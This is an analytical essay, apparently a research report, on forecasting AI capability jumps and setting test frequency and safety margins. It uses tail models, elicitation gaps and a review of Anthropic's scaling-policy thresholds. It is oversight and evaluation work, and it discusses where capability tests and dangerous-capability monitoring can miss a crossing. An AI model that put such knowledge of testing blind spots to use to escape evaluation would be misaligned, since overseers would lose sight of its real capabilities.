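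He also revised his longer-range forecasts in response to news. In August 2025 he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25 to 15 percent. In 2026 he raised it to just under 30 percent, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Revisions this large are common. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved their median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that is more useful to a company than all its human software engineers. This change took place within three months, partly because METR had revised its time horizons.

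### Predicting scores from smaller models

Developers can also forecast a large model's test results with scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the results of smaller models. The method fails when the smaller models all score near zero, because there is no trend to extend. Testers face this problem with any dangerous ability that no model yet has.

Van Adrichem and colleagues addressed this by making the tests easier in small steps. In two versions of their method, they showed each model part of a worked solution, either by cutting it short or by hiding some of its words. In a third, a stronger model influenced each word the tested model wrote. They then fitted one curve to the results at every level of help:

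accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) / (1 + e^(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))))

C is the logarithm of compute or model size, H is the amount of help, and the other letters are numbers fitted to the data. F and L let accuracy stay flat at first, and A lets it level off below 100 percent. Help and scale appear in the same sum, so more of one can make up for less of the other. Small models with a lot of help therefore provide information about large models with none. To forecast a large model's unaided score, the researchers enter its size and set H to zero.

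Across several model families and three benchmarks, this method reduced the median forecast error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. One test used the version with a stronger model and fitted the curve to Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations. The curve predicted the score of the model trained with a thousand times as much compute to within three points. An ordinary scaling law's prediction was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when it was also fitted to models trained with up to 10²² operations.

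These errors are large enough to matter for a safety margin. Near a score of 50 percent, an error of 4.3 percentage points equals about 0.8 ECI points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and 2.1 on one as shallow as WeirdML. An error of 21 percentage points equals 4.4 ECI points on the steeper benchmark and 11 on the shallower one, and either is more than most recent steps.

Other studies report smaller errors on easier forecasts. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional S-shaped curve. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in training compute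 if the ratio of training text to model size is fixed. That condition may explain some of the disagreement with Lourie and colleagues, who found that small changes to an experiment can completely alter the trend.

Forecasts would have some error even with a perfect curve. Benchmark scores fluctuate between the last few checkpoints of a training run, and *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes that the size of these fluctuations sets a minimum for the forecast error. In a test with a 13-billion-parameter model and 30 tasks, noisier tasks had larger forecast errors. A low average error also doesn't rule out large errors on individual tasks, since a method can be accurate on 65 tasks and badly wrong on the one that matters for safety.

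### Could anyone have seen the largest jumps coming?

One argument that large jumps can be foreseen is that developers track many of the inputs. A developer knows how much compute it has bought, which improvements worked in small experiments and how its unfinished models score. Anthropic shared forecasts of a future model's results with METR. New methods also become visible before they reach their full effect. OpenAI released o1-preview three months before it demonstrated o3, so the public already knew that reasoning models existed. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the acceleration in 2026 should have surprised nobody, because people inside the companies had been openly warning of it.

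The opposing view is that the most important surprises came from methods whose effects forecasters had not expected. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, the best score was about 2 percent until OpenAI announced a score of about 24 percent for o3. Cotra had registered her forecasts for 2025 a week earlier, and they were too high on nearly every benchmark except this one. Informed people also did not foresee the acceleration of 2026. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial one, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress that year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

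Knowing the cause of a possible jump doesn't guarantee a good forecast, as Greenblatt's overestimate for 2025 shows. A developer that prepared for every plausible jump of this kind would often build safeguards before they were needed, which costs money but is safer than building them late.

The evidence supports the view that jumps can be foreseen when they come from larger training runs or combinations of known improvements, but not when they come from new methods, at least until the first results appear. Scaling-law studies report low forecast errors, but they mostly compare models trained in similar ways. A curve fitted to models without reasoning training could not have predicted how much that training would add. Scaling-law studies therefore estimate the usual forecast errors but not the rare, large ones that probably determine the tail.

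Developers also have a large advantage over outsiders, who learn of a new method only when the company announces it or releases a model. But even with full access, developers may not quickly recognize what a model can do. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15, nearly four months earlier, had been low. METR thought it plausible, though, that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

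## How the tail sets test frequency and safety margins

A developer that can't foresee the largest jumps can test more often or keep a larger safety margin. How much each helps depends on how heavy the tail of the jump distribution is, and we can calculate this with a simple model.

### The margin for a single release

Suppose a tester finds that the current model has a headroom of h ECI points. The next record-setting model adds a random step, X. If X is larger than h, the new model is past the threshold before anyone has tested it, which is an unseen crossing. The developer chooses the chance p of an unseen crossing that it will tolerate, and its safety margin is the smallest h for which

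P(X > h) ≤ p

In the exponential example, with an average step of two points, the margin is 2 · ln(1/p). In the power-law example, with the same average and a tail index of 2, it is 1/√p.

| Tolerated chance per release | Exponential margin | Power-law margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6 points | 3.2 points |
| 1% | 9.2 points | 10 points |
| 0.1% | 13.8 points | 31.6 points |
| 0.01% | 18.4 points | 100 points |

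At a tolerance of 1 percent, the shape of the tail hardly affects the safety margin. Each tenfold cut in tolerance below that adds 4.6 points to the margin for an exponential tail but multiplies the margin for a power-law tail by about 3.2, so at strict tolerances the margin depends mainly on the tail's shape.

Developers may need stricter tolerances than they first think. A developer that accepts a 1 percent chance of an unseen crossing in a year, with four releases and five separate thresholds, has to keep the chance to about 0.05 percent for each threshold at each release. That requires a margin of 15 points under the exponential and 45 under the power law. If only one in a hundred unseen crossings would lead to a catastrophe, however, a 1 percent tolerance per release corresponds to a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per release.

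The effect of only suspecting a heavy tail also depends on the developer's tolerance. If the developer gives the power law a weight of 10 percent and the exponential 90 percent, its margin at a 0.1 percent tolerance is 14.8 points, only one point more than with the exponential alone. At a 0.01 percent tolerance, the same weights raise the margin from 18.4 points to 31.6.

### Testing every fourth release

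If the developer tests only every fourth release, four steps can add up between tests. The sum of four exponential steps follows a gamma distribution, which gives margins of 20.1 points at a 1 percent tolerance and 26.1 at 0.1 percent.

The power-law sum has no such convenient formula, but a good approximation exists. When four power-law steps add up to something very large, the usual reason is that one of them is enormous, while the other three contribute their ordinary total of about six points. Any of the four can be the enormous one, so

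P(sum of four steps > h) ≈ 4 / (h − 6)²

| Tests | Exponential, 1% | Exponential, 0.1% | Power law, 1% | Power law, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every release | 9.2 | 13.8 | 10 | 31.6 |
| Every second release | 13.3 | 18.5 | 16 | 47 |
| Every fourth release | 20.1 | 26.1 | 26 | 69 |

The table exaggerates the benefit of frequent tests, because a developer that tests every release takes the tolerated risk four times, while one that tests every fourth release takes it once. To keep the total risk over four releases at 1 percent, the frequent tester must limit the risk of each release to 0.25 percent. Its margin is then 12 points under the exponential, eight less than the infrequent tester's, and 20 points under the power law, six less. If the total risk is 0.1 percent, the power-law margins are 63 points for the frequent tester and 69 for the infrequent one. The six-point difference in both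 power-law cases is the ordinary progress of the other three models. Frequent testing removes that progress from the margin, but the margin must still cover one large step.

The margin also has to cover the time a developer needs to respond. If a developer tests every release but needs two more release cycles to build stronger safeguards, the margin has to cover three steps instead of one. At a 1 percent tolerance, this raises the margin from 9.2 points to 16.8 under the exponential and from 10 to about 21 under the power law.

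### Cutting up the step

Tests on checkpoints during training can bring the margin below one full step. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 ECI points. A developer that tests whenever compute has grown by a factor r then sees at most this much new capability between tests:

gain between tests = 15 · log₁₀(r)

With a test at every doubling, the gain between tests is 4.5 points. A jump of 31.6 points would appear as seven such gains, rather than all at once in a single test of the finished model. The tail of the distribution across models no longer matters much, because the developer can stop training partway.

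A model keeps training while testers work, but late in a run it improves little in that time. If a 90-day run uses compute at a constant rate and a ten-day test starts at the halfway point, the model gains about 1.3 points before the result arrives.

A more serious difficulty is that some abilities may not grow smoothly. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) observes that a model's loss can decline steadily while an ability arrives abruptly. It proposes that researchers judge warning signals as they would weather forecasts, by using them to predict when an ability will appear, with an error range, and counting false alarms on training runs where it never does. Its warning system raised no false alarms in 18 runs where researchers had deliberately blocked the ability, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15 percent. Only a signal from the model's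 internal circuits gave early warning, so a developer that tracks only test scores may see no change until the ability has appeared.

Checkpoint tests also have to continue through reinforcement learning, where the number of operations predicts the gain poorly. A developer using a new training method has no established rate like the 15 points in the example, so it can only start with short intervals between tests and lengthen them once it has seen how fast scores change.

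### What should trigger a test?

A developer can schedule tests by the calendar, by effective compute, by release, or by how surprising recent results are.

| Trigger | What it catches in time | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Gradual improvements to a model already in use | A model that staff start using just after a test |
| Effective compute | A jump from a larger training run, during the run | New methods, better prompting and better tools |
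| Release | Any jump, before the public has the model | Harm from models used only inside the company |
| Observed surprise | Unusually fast progress below the threshold | A single jump past the threshold |

Internal use makes the biggest difference to this comparison. Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview 42 days before the company announced it. A rule that required tests only before release would have allowed those 42 days of internal use without a test. A test every three months, on dates unrelated to the model's development, would have had a 46 percent chance of falling within that period.

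Another weakness of testing on a fixed calendar is that the number of models released between tests can vary. If releases arrive at random, with an average of one between tests, some intervals contain two or three. For exponential jumps, the margin needed at a 1 percent tolerance is then about 12.4 points, compared with 9.2 when every release is tested. If the pace of progress doubles, twice as much capability also accumulates between tests.

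Basing tests on effective compute makes them more frequent when progress speeds up, and can trigger a test before anyone uses the model. But a developer can count a new algorithm towards effective compute only after measuring how much it helps. The trigger therefore works best for jumps that developers can foresee, and worst for a new method like the one behind the first reasoning models.

A surprise trigger adds little testing. For example, a developer could run a quick general index on every model and order a full safety test when the score rises by more than five points. That would happen at 8 percent of releases in the exponential example and 4 percent in the power-law example. But if the headroom is ten points and the next model gains 12, that model has already crossed the threshold when the trigger goes off. The trigger would also miss a jump in one domain that barely changes the general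 score. Scheduled tests are therefore still needed, though the trigger can justify extra ones.

The most protective rule is to test before anyone outside the training team uses a model, and to treat the first internal use as a release. Tests triggered by compute would cover the training run, and tests at regular intervals would cover models already in use, which can become more capable through better tools and fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described a partial version of this combination, with tests at four times the compute of the last tested model, including during training, and a retest every three months to account for fine-tuning. At 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, a fourfold increase would use nine points of the 9.2-point margin between two tests.

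A change in how people use a model can also be a reason to test it. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which the European Union uses to apply its AI Act, suggests user access and inference compute as possible triggers, along with time, training compute and stages of development. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while answering, and a developer can increase it without further training.

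### Estimating the average step

The margins so far assume that the developer knows the average step exactly. If it has only n past steps, with a sum of S, the predictive formula for exponential steps gives

margin = S · (p^(−1/n) − 1)

| Past steps, averaging 2 points | Margin at 1% | Margin at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.1 points | 29.8 points |
| 15 | 10.8 points | 17.5 points |
| Average known exactly | 9.2 points | 13.8 points |

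With five past steps, the 0.1 percent margin is almost as wide as under the power law with a known average. A developer that has just adopted a new training method has about as little data, since steps from before the change may be of little use in predicting the next one. The formula therefore implies a wider margin for the first few models trained with a new method, narrowing as the record grows.

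### Test error

The measured headroom is also uncertain. If the test's error follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, and steps are exponential with mean m, the error multiplies the chance of an unseen crossing by e^(s²/2m²). To cancel this, the developer needs

extra margin = s² / (2m)

A recent ECI score has a standard error of about two points. With an average step of two points, this error adds one point to the safety margin. Under the power law, it adds about half a point at a 1 percent tolerance and less at stricter tolerances, because a two-point error barely changes the chance of a very large step.

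Test error adds more to the safety margin when capability is measured by time horizon. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, or a standard error of about 0.9 doublings. The average step in horizon since GPT-4 was 0.48 doublings. If steps are exponentially distributed with that average, a 1 percent tolerance requires a margin of 2.2 doublings, and test error adds another 0.8. A developer using this measure would have needed a threshold of about 40 hours, more than eight times the measured horizon. METR's tasks gave unreliable results beyond 16 hours.

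### The elicitation gap

An elicitation gap always makes the model look safer than it is, whereas ordinary errors can make it look either safer or more dangerous. Recent evidence suggests that the size of the gap varies greatly between tests.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks, with far larger token budgets than usual and many answer submissions allowed.

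| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On the first two benchmarks, gains varied between models by about as much as the average gain, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Near a score of 50 percent, a gain of 12 percentage points equals about 2.4 ECI points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and about 5.9 on one as shallow as WeirdML.

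For cyber thresholds, the gap may be larger than any of these figures. McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models on 71 hacking exercises, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so the true gap is unknown. An attacker with more money could go further than the testers did. The study also used only simple methods that work on any benchmark, so all its estimates of the gap are minimums.

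Larger budgets also helped newer models solve harder tasks more reliably. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later ones generally kept gaining. If this pattern is general, tests with a fixed budget understate the newest models' capabilities the most. The measured steps between models are then too small, and a developer that estimates the tail from them will choose too narrow a margin. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations across a wide range of budgets for this reason.

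Using more tokens is only one way to improve a model's performance. METR (2024) proposed a safety margin for later improvements made by the developer before the next test, or by outsiders who misuse the model, particularly if they steal its weights (the trained numbers that make up the model). Thieves could fine-tune the model for a dangerous task, which ordinary customers often can't do. In its guidelines for testers (2024), METR therefore aims for a score that represents what the model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement.

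*Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* expresses improvements made after training as compute-equivalent gains, the factor by which a developer would have to multiply training compute to get the same benefit. At 15 ECI points per tenfold increase in training compute, better tools equivalent to a doubling of compute would add 4.5 points to the safety margin, and tools equivalent to a fivefold increase would add 10.5.

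Nobody can prove that a test has closed the gap between a model's measured performance and its best performance. According to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, training a model on human demonstrations would not reveal its best performance if it can do better with inhuman strategies. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues more broadly that evaluations can't establish an upper bound on capabilities. Developers should therefore treat any estimate of the gap as partly a guess.

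### Adding the components

The safety margin includes the full average elicitation gap because the gap is always in the same direction. The uncertainty around that average behaves like test error, and if the two are independent, their variances add.

Suppose a developer has 15 past steps averaging two points, a test error of two points, and an estimated elicitation gap of three points, give or take two.

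| Component | Margin at 1% | Margin at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential step, average known | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| Extra for estimating the average from 15 steps | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Extra for test error and uncertainty about the gap | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Average elicitation gap | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Total | 15.4 | 21.8 |

At the recent pace of about 15 ECI points a year, these margins equal roughly 12 and 17 months of progress. For the power-law example with a known average, the total at a 0.1 percent tolerance would be about 35 points, or 28 months.

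A simpler method is to add up a cautious value for each component. With 99th percentiles, this gives 23.1 points instead of 15.4 at the 1 percent tolerance, because it assumes that an extreme step, test error and gap occur together. The 15.4-point margin is right only if the components are independent. If the same new method that produces a large jump also makes the model's capabilities harder to elicit, large steps and large gaps will occur together, and the true margin will lie between the two figures.

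The table also uses steps in general capability. For a cyber threshold, the developer should use steps in cyber capability, which can be larger. If it converts general scores into cyber scores, it should allow for how loosely the two are related.

### The cost of frequent tests

Good tests take a long time. METR runs each task six times, for a total of about a thousand runs, which should take a day. In practice, its infrastructure breaks, tasks need repairs, and staff have to check suspicious runs for cheating. Anthropic found that trials with human participants, which give some of the best evidence about misuse, are especially slow. Large token budgets also make tests expensive. McFadyen and colleagues allowed ten attempts at each of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, with up to 30 million tokens per attempt, so one model could use up to 30 billion tokens on a single benchmark.

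Not every test has to be this thorough. Suppose a quick test has a standard error of four points and a thorough one has an error of two. At a 1 percent tolerance with exponential steps, a developer that runs the quick test at every release needs a margin of about 13 points, while one that runs the thorough test at every fourth release needs about 21. Running the quick test every time is therefore better despite its larger error, as long as the test isn't biased. Anthropic's account suggests combining the two kinds of test, using quick question-and-answer tests to determine when to start slower, more realistic ones.

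Testers can also save money by using large token budgets only on tests where the extra tokens still raise scores. On SWE-bench Pro, nearly doubling the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens raised the score by only 0.3 percentage points, while scores on the hacking exercises were still rising at 50 million.

### When the headroom is too small to measure

A wide margin is of little use if the test is saturated and can't show how much of the margin is left. Kinniment and colleagues say the abilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure", and harder tasks can only partly solve the problem. Cotra points out that people usually split a project lasting months into shorter pieces, so the whole may not be fundamentally harder than the pieces. In the extreme case, AI agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on a project of any size. She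 doubts that this would fully work, but thinks it might for a surprisingly large class of software projects. If it does, a threshold that looked several doublings away could be much closer.

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research shows how small the headroom can become relative to the error. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own later estimate of the acceleration had a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, so a headroom of 0.03 was far too small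 to support any decision.

When a test can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, the cautious response is to act as if it has, because the test gives no reason to rely on the old safeguards. This gives developers a reason to build harder tests before they need them, since a better test could show that the model is still some distance below the threshold.

### Does a wide margin forbid everything?

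A 35-point margin would take effect more than two years before the expected crossing, and a 100-point margin almost seven years before. Critics can fairly object that such a rule would treat nearly every advanced model as dangerous and that developers would abandon it.

But the rule still allows a developer with too little headroom to release a model, provided it has stronger safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should both add safety margins to their thresholds and specify safeguards in advance, because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. Specifying safeguards in advance reduces the margin needed. In the earlier example, a developer needed 16.8 points of margin if building safeguards took two releases' worth of time, but 9.2 if they were ready to switch on.

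A developer can also choose a margin by weighing its cost against the cost of a crossing. If each point of margin costs c and an unseen crossing costs L, the total expected cost is lowest at a margin of 2 · ln(L/2c) under the exponential and (2L/c)^(1/3) under the power law. If a crossing costs as much as 1,000 points of margin, the best margins are nearly the same, at 12.4 and 12.6 points. If it costs as much as 100,000 points, they are 21.6 and 58.5. At that cost, the best margin under the power law still leaves a 0.03 percent chance of an unseen crossing, about 15 times the chance under the exponential. When the tail is heavy, widening the margin reduces risk so slowly that the developer does better to spend some of the money on limiting the harm from a crossing.

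Staged release is one way to limit the harm from an unseen crossing. A developer first gives the model to a small group of vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and widens access as evidence accumulates. If this cuts the expected harm from an unseen crossing to a tenth, the developer can tolerate ten times the chance of one at the same overall risk. Raising the tolerance from 0.1 to 1 percent reduces the required margin by 4.6 points under the exponential and 21.6 under the power law. Staged release doesn't prevent theft of the weights or harm from internal use, so those risks still need the stricter tolerance.

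Early-warning levels are another common proposal. The developer sets a lower level some distance below the real threshold, and a model that reaches it sets off the work on stronger safeguards. This is much less disruptive than requiring the safeguards from the start, but it fails if a single step clears both levels. Suppose the warning level is five points above the current model and the threshold is ten points above the warning level. Among steps that pass the warning level, the share that also pass the threshold is

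exponential: e^(−10/2) = 0.7 percent

power law: (5/15)² = 11 percent

The warning almost always comes in time for at least one more release under the exponential, but it comes too late in one case out of nine under the power law. If the warning level is ten points away instead of five, the failure rate stays at 0.7 percent under the exponential but rises to 25 percent under the power law, where a step large enough to reach a distant warning level is likely to go far beyond it. A developer that takes a heavy tail seriously therefore can't wait for the warning before starting work on the safeguards that take longest to build.

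## Test frequency, thresholds and margins in company policies and law

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) set a fixed test interval and a numerical safety margin. The company has since replaced both with regular reports and case-by-case judgement, and other developers have also dropped their fixed intervals. All these rules depend on assumptions about how large the next capability jump could be, but the companies rarely state those assumptions.

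### The sixfold buffer

Under version 1, Anthropic had to test for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training. It also aimed for a buffer: a model that passed its tests should still be below the threshold after a sixfold increase in effective compute. At 15 ECI points for each tenfold increase, the rate in the earlier illustrations, the test interval is 9 points and the buffer is 11.7. The difference of nearly three points allowed training to continue during testing.

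These rules work well if developers sometimes scale up enormously. A model trained with a hundred times its predecessor's effective compute would gain 30 points, but Anthropic would already have tested it at four, 16 and 64 times. The rules protect less against gains from better tools or a new training method, which only the three-month tests would catch.

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance after a year and reported in its log of policy updates that it had finished its latest tests three days late. At 15 points a year, three days of progress is about 0.1 points, so this lapse hardly mattered. Two other lapses were more serious. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason in writing, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. An elicitation gap of three points would have used up the room that the buffer left for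 continued training.

Anthropic argued that the missing buffer posed little risk for the time being because capability improved "more smoothly with scale". This argument depends on there being no sudden jumps. The company added that it might need numerical predictions later.

### From a fixed buffer to an argument

Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024, dropped the sixfold buffer and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. Anthropic dropped the buffer because the science of evaluations was not yet advanced enough to predict confidently how large it should be.

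However, uncertainty about the right margin is a poor reason not to set a number. Under the predictive formula for exponential steps, a developer that knows less about the average step needs a wider margin. Anthropic's complaint about rushed tests is more convincing, and version 2 of its policy addressed it by separating quick tests from thorough ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment when a quick one found a model "notably more capable" than the last model assessed comprehensively. A model met this standard if its results on automated tests in dangerous domains had improved at least as much as they would from a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for the second trigger because it had no way to measure those improvements.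 The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time.

Anthropic then had to argue that the model was far enough below each threshold, and if it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. This was a strength, because a saturated test or a very uncertain result would count against the company. The policy also required informal forecasts of how much results would improve before the next round of testing. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase. With four points of headroom, for example, the limit would have to be a factor of about 1.8.

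The policy required Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible methods for improving finished models. The margin therefore covered expected improvements but not surprising ones, which matter most if capability jumps are heavy-tailed.

Version 2 also set an early-warning level for AI research, the ability to complete a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. If a model fell short of this level, Anthropic could rule out its two thresholds for automated research. METR's time horizons are a different measure, but they suggest models passed through the two-to-eight-hour range in the six months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but said it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence and that the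 assessments were more subjective than it would like.

### Version 3

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. The first version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

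That argument could justify weaker safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, but it does not justify knowing less about how close models are to the threshold, because a developer can measure that distance without pausing.

Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 8, 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Cotra still described that version as the latest in November. Each report covers Anthropic's models up to a date no more than 30 days before publication, so the information in it can be seven months old by the time the next one appears. In seven months, Anthropic's models gain about 8 points at their old pace of 13.6 points a year, and about 16 at twice that pace.

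Two further rules cover capability jumps that happen between reports. Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

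These rules make sense if capability jumps are heavy-tailed, because a large jump triggers an analysis immediately, while the regular reports cover gradual progress. But the policy doesn't define "significantly" numerically, and the 30 days begin when Anthropic reaches its judgement, which has no deadline. The policy also no longer requires any particular distance between a model and a threshold.

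Critics have questioned both the reports and the company's willingness to stick to its thresholds. METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of the first Risk Report, from February, and found its conclusion inadequately supported, partly because the report neglected the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, a leading developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would prefer them to honour the thresholds in both cases.

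### Doubling the rate of progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how difficult it is to write a rule about jumps. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress.

Dramatic acceleration requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" aggregate AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and a continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

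In the policy's worked example, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate would mean two years' progress in one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold (9²). At 15 ECI points for each tenfold increase, that is 28.6 points a year instead of 14.3.

Anthropic has changed this definition twice since February. Version 3.0 described AI compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic specified twice the progress, which is a much higher bar. Anthropic's staff informally estimated in October that AI made them about 12 times faster, so AI would probably have already crossed a threshold based on productivity.

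Under the July revision, a model does not meet the threshold if AI greatly speeds up research but other sources of progress slow down, so that the overall pace stays constant. Anthropic excluded this case because the trend might just continue. It said the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, and that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

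Both changes have reasonable explanations, but both make the threshold harder to cross. Under the July wording, AI could do most of a company's research without crossing the threshold if the overall pace did not rise enough. That company would still face many of the security and oversight risks the threshold is supposed to address.

### One jump or a doubled pace?

The minimum of three generations applies only to the old rate. The policy sets no minimum period for measuring the new rate, so a single jump can look like a doubled pace, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. The measured pace doubles if a model's lead over the trend is at least as large as the progress expected during the period. Mythos Preview's lead of 5.8 points was enough for any period up to about five months. Over nine months, a model would need a lead of 10.2 points.

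Averaging over more models reduces false alarms but delays real ones. Suppose a developer releases four models a year and its true pace remains 13.6 points a year, so the average step is 3.4 points. It raises an alarm whenever its latest steps average at least 6.8 points, twice the expected size. The table shows the chance of a false alarm at each check when step sizes follow an exponential distribution and when they follow a power law with a tail index of 2.

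| Steps averaged | False alarm, exponential | False alarm, power law | Time to show a real doubling if steps are even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 6.3% | 3 months |
| 3 | 6.2% | 4.4% | 9 months |
| 6 | 2.0% | about 3% | 18 months |

The exponential causes more false alarms when the average covers only one step, because a step of 6.8 points is only moderately large, but the power law causes more when it covers six, because one very large step can keep the average high for a year and a half. Averaging therefore protects less against false alarms when the tail is heavy.

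In either case, the delay lets models gain more than the developer planned for. With even steps, detecting a doubled pace takes three steps, or nine months. The models gain 20.4 points in that time, 10.2 more than planned. Real steps vary in size, which makes detection less certain. If their sizes follow an exponential distribution, the three-step average has only a 42 percent chance of reaching the alarm level after those nine months.

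The developer could use the median of the last three steps instead of their average, since one enormous step can't raise the median by itself. This cuts the false-alarm rate to 5.0 percent with exponential steps and 1.1 percent with power-law steps. But with exponential steps, it also lowers the chance of detecting a real doubling after nine months from 42 to 31 percent.

A jump can also inflate the old pace. If the three generations used for the baseline took nine months and one of them came out 5.8 points above the trend, the old pace would appear to be 21.3 points a year instead of 13.6, and the threshold would rise from 27.2 points a year to 42.7. Anthropic's choice of the fastest earlier period makes this more likely, because that period is the most likely to contain a large jump.

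*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic was fairly confident that its 2025 speed-up had come from causes other than AI, although it thought AI had become a key reason the faster pace continued. If the start of the speed-up counts as progress without significant help from AI, it could belong in the baseline, which would make a later doubling harder to reach. Brinsa describes a possible error in the opposite direction, in which Anthropic's relatively slow progress before late 2025 makes the later increase look larger than it was.

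The policy partly guards against false alarms by requiring that the trend seem likely to accelerate further, so a jump that Anthropic considered a one-time event would not qualify. But the alarm then depends on how the company interprets a few recent models. In September, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had probably been a one-time jump, and two months later it decided that the model had met the threshold.

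### The dispute over the threshold

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, covering its models up to July 15. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog analysis of the report, the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less confident because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

METR accepted the low rating but thought that the public report understated the acceleration and that the July models might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, which was too close to two to settle the question.

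The measured acceleration rose as newer models entered the data. Mowshowitz traces the increase through Anthropic's system cards. The estimate was 1.5 or more in one from late September and about 1.7 in another, then 1.9 in METR's analysis, which included recent internal models. If the pace had already doubled, averaging would produce this pattern, because early estimates would include little of the faster period. A series of lucky steps could also produce it.

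In an October 26 filing for its planned stock market listing, Zinner reports, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2 it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

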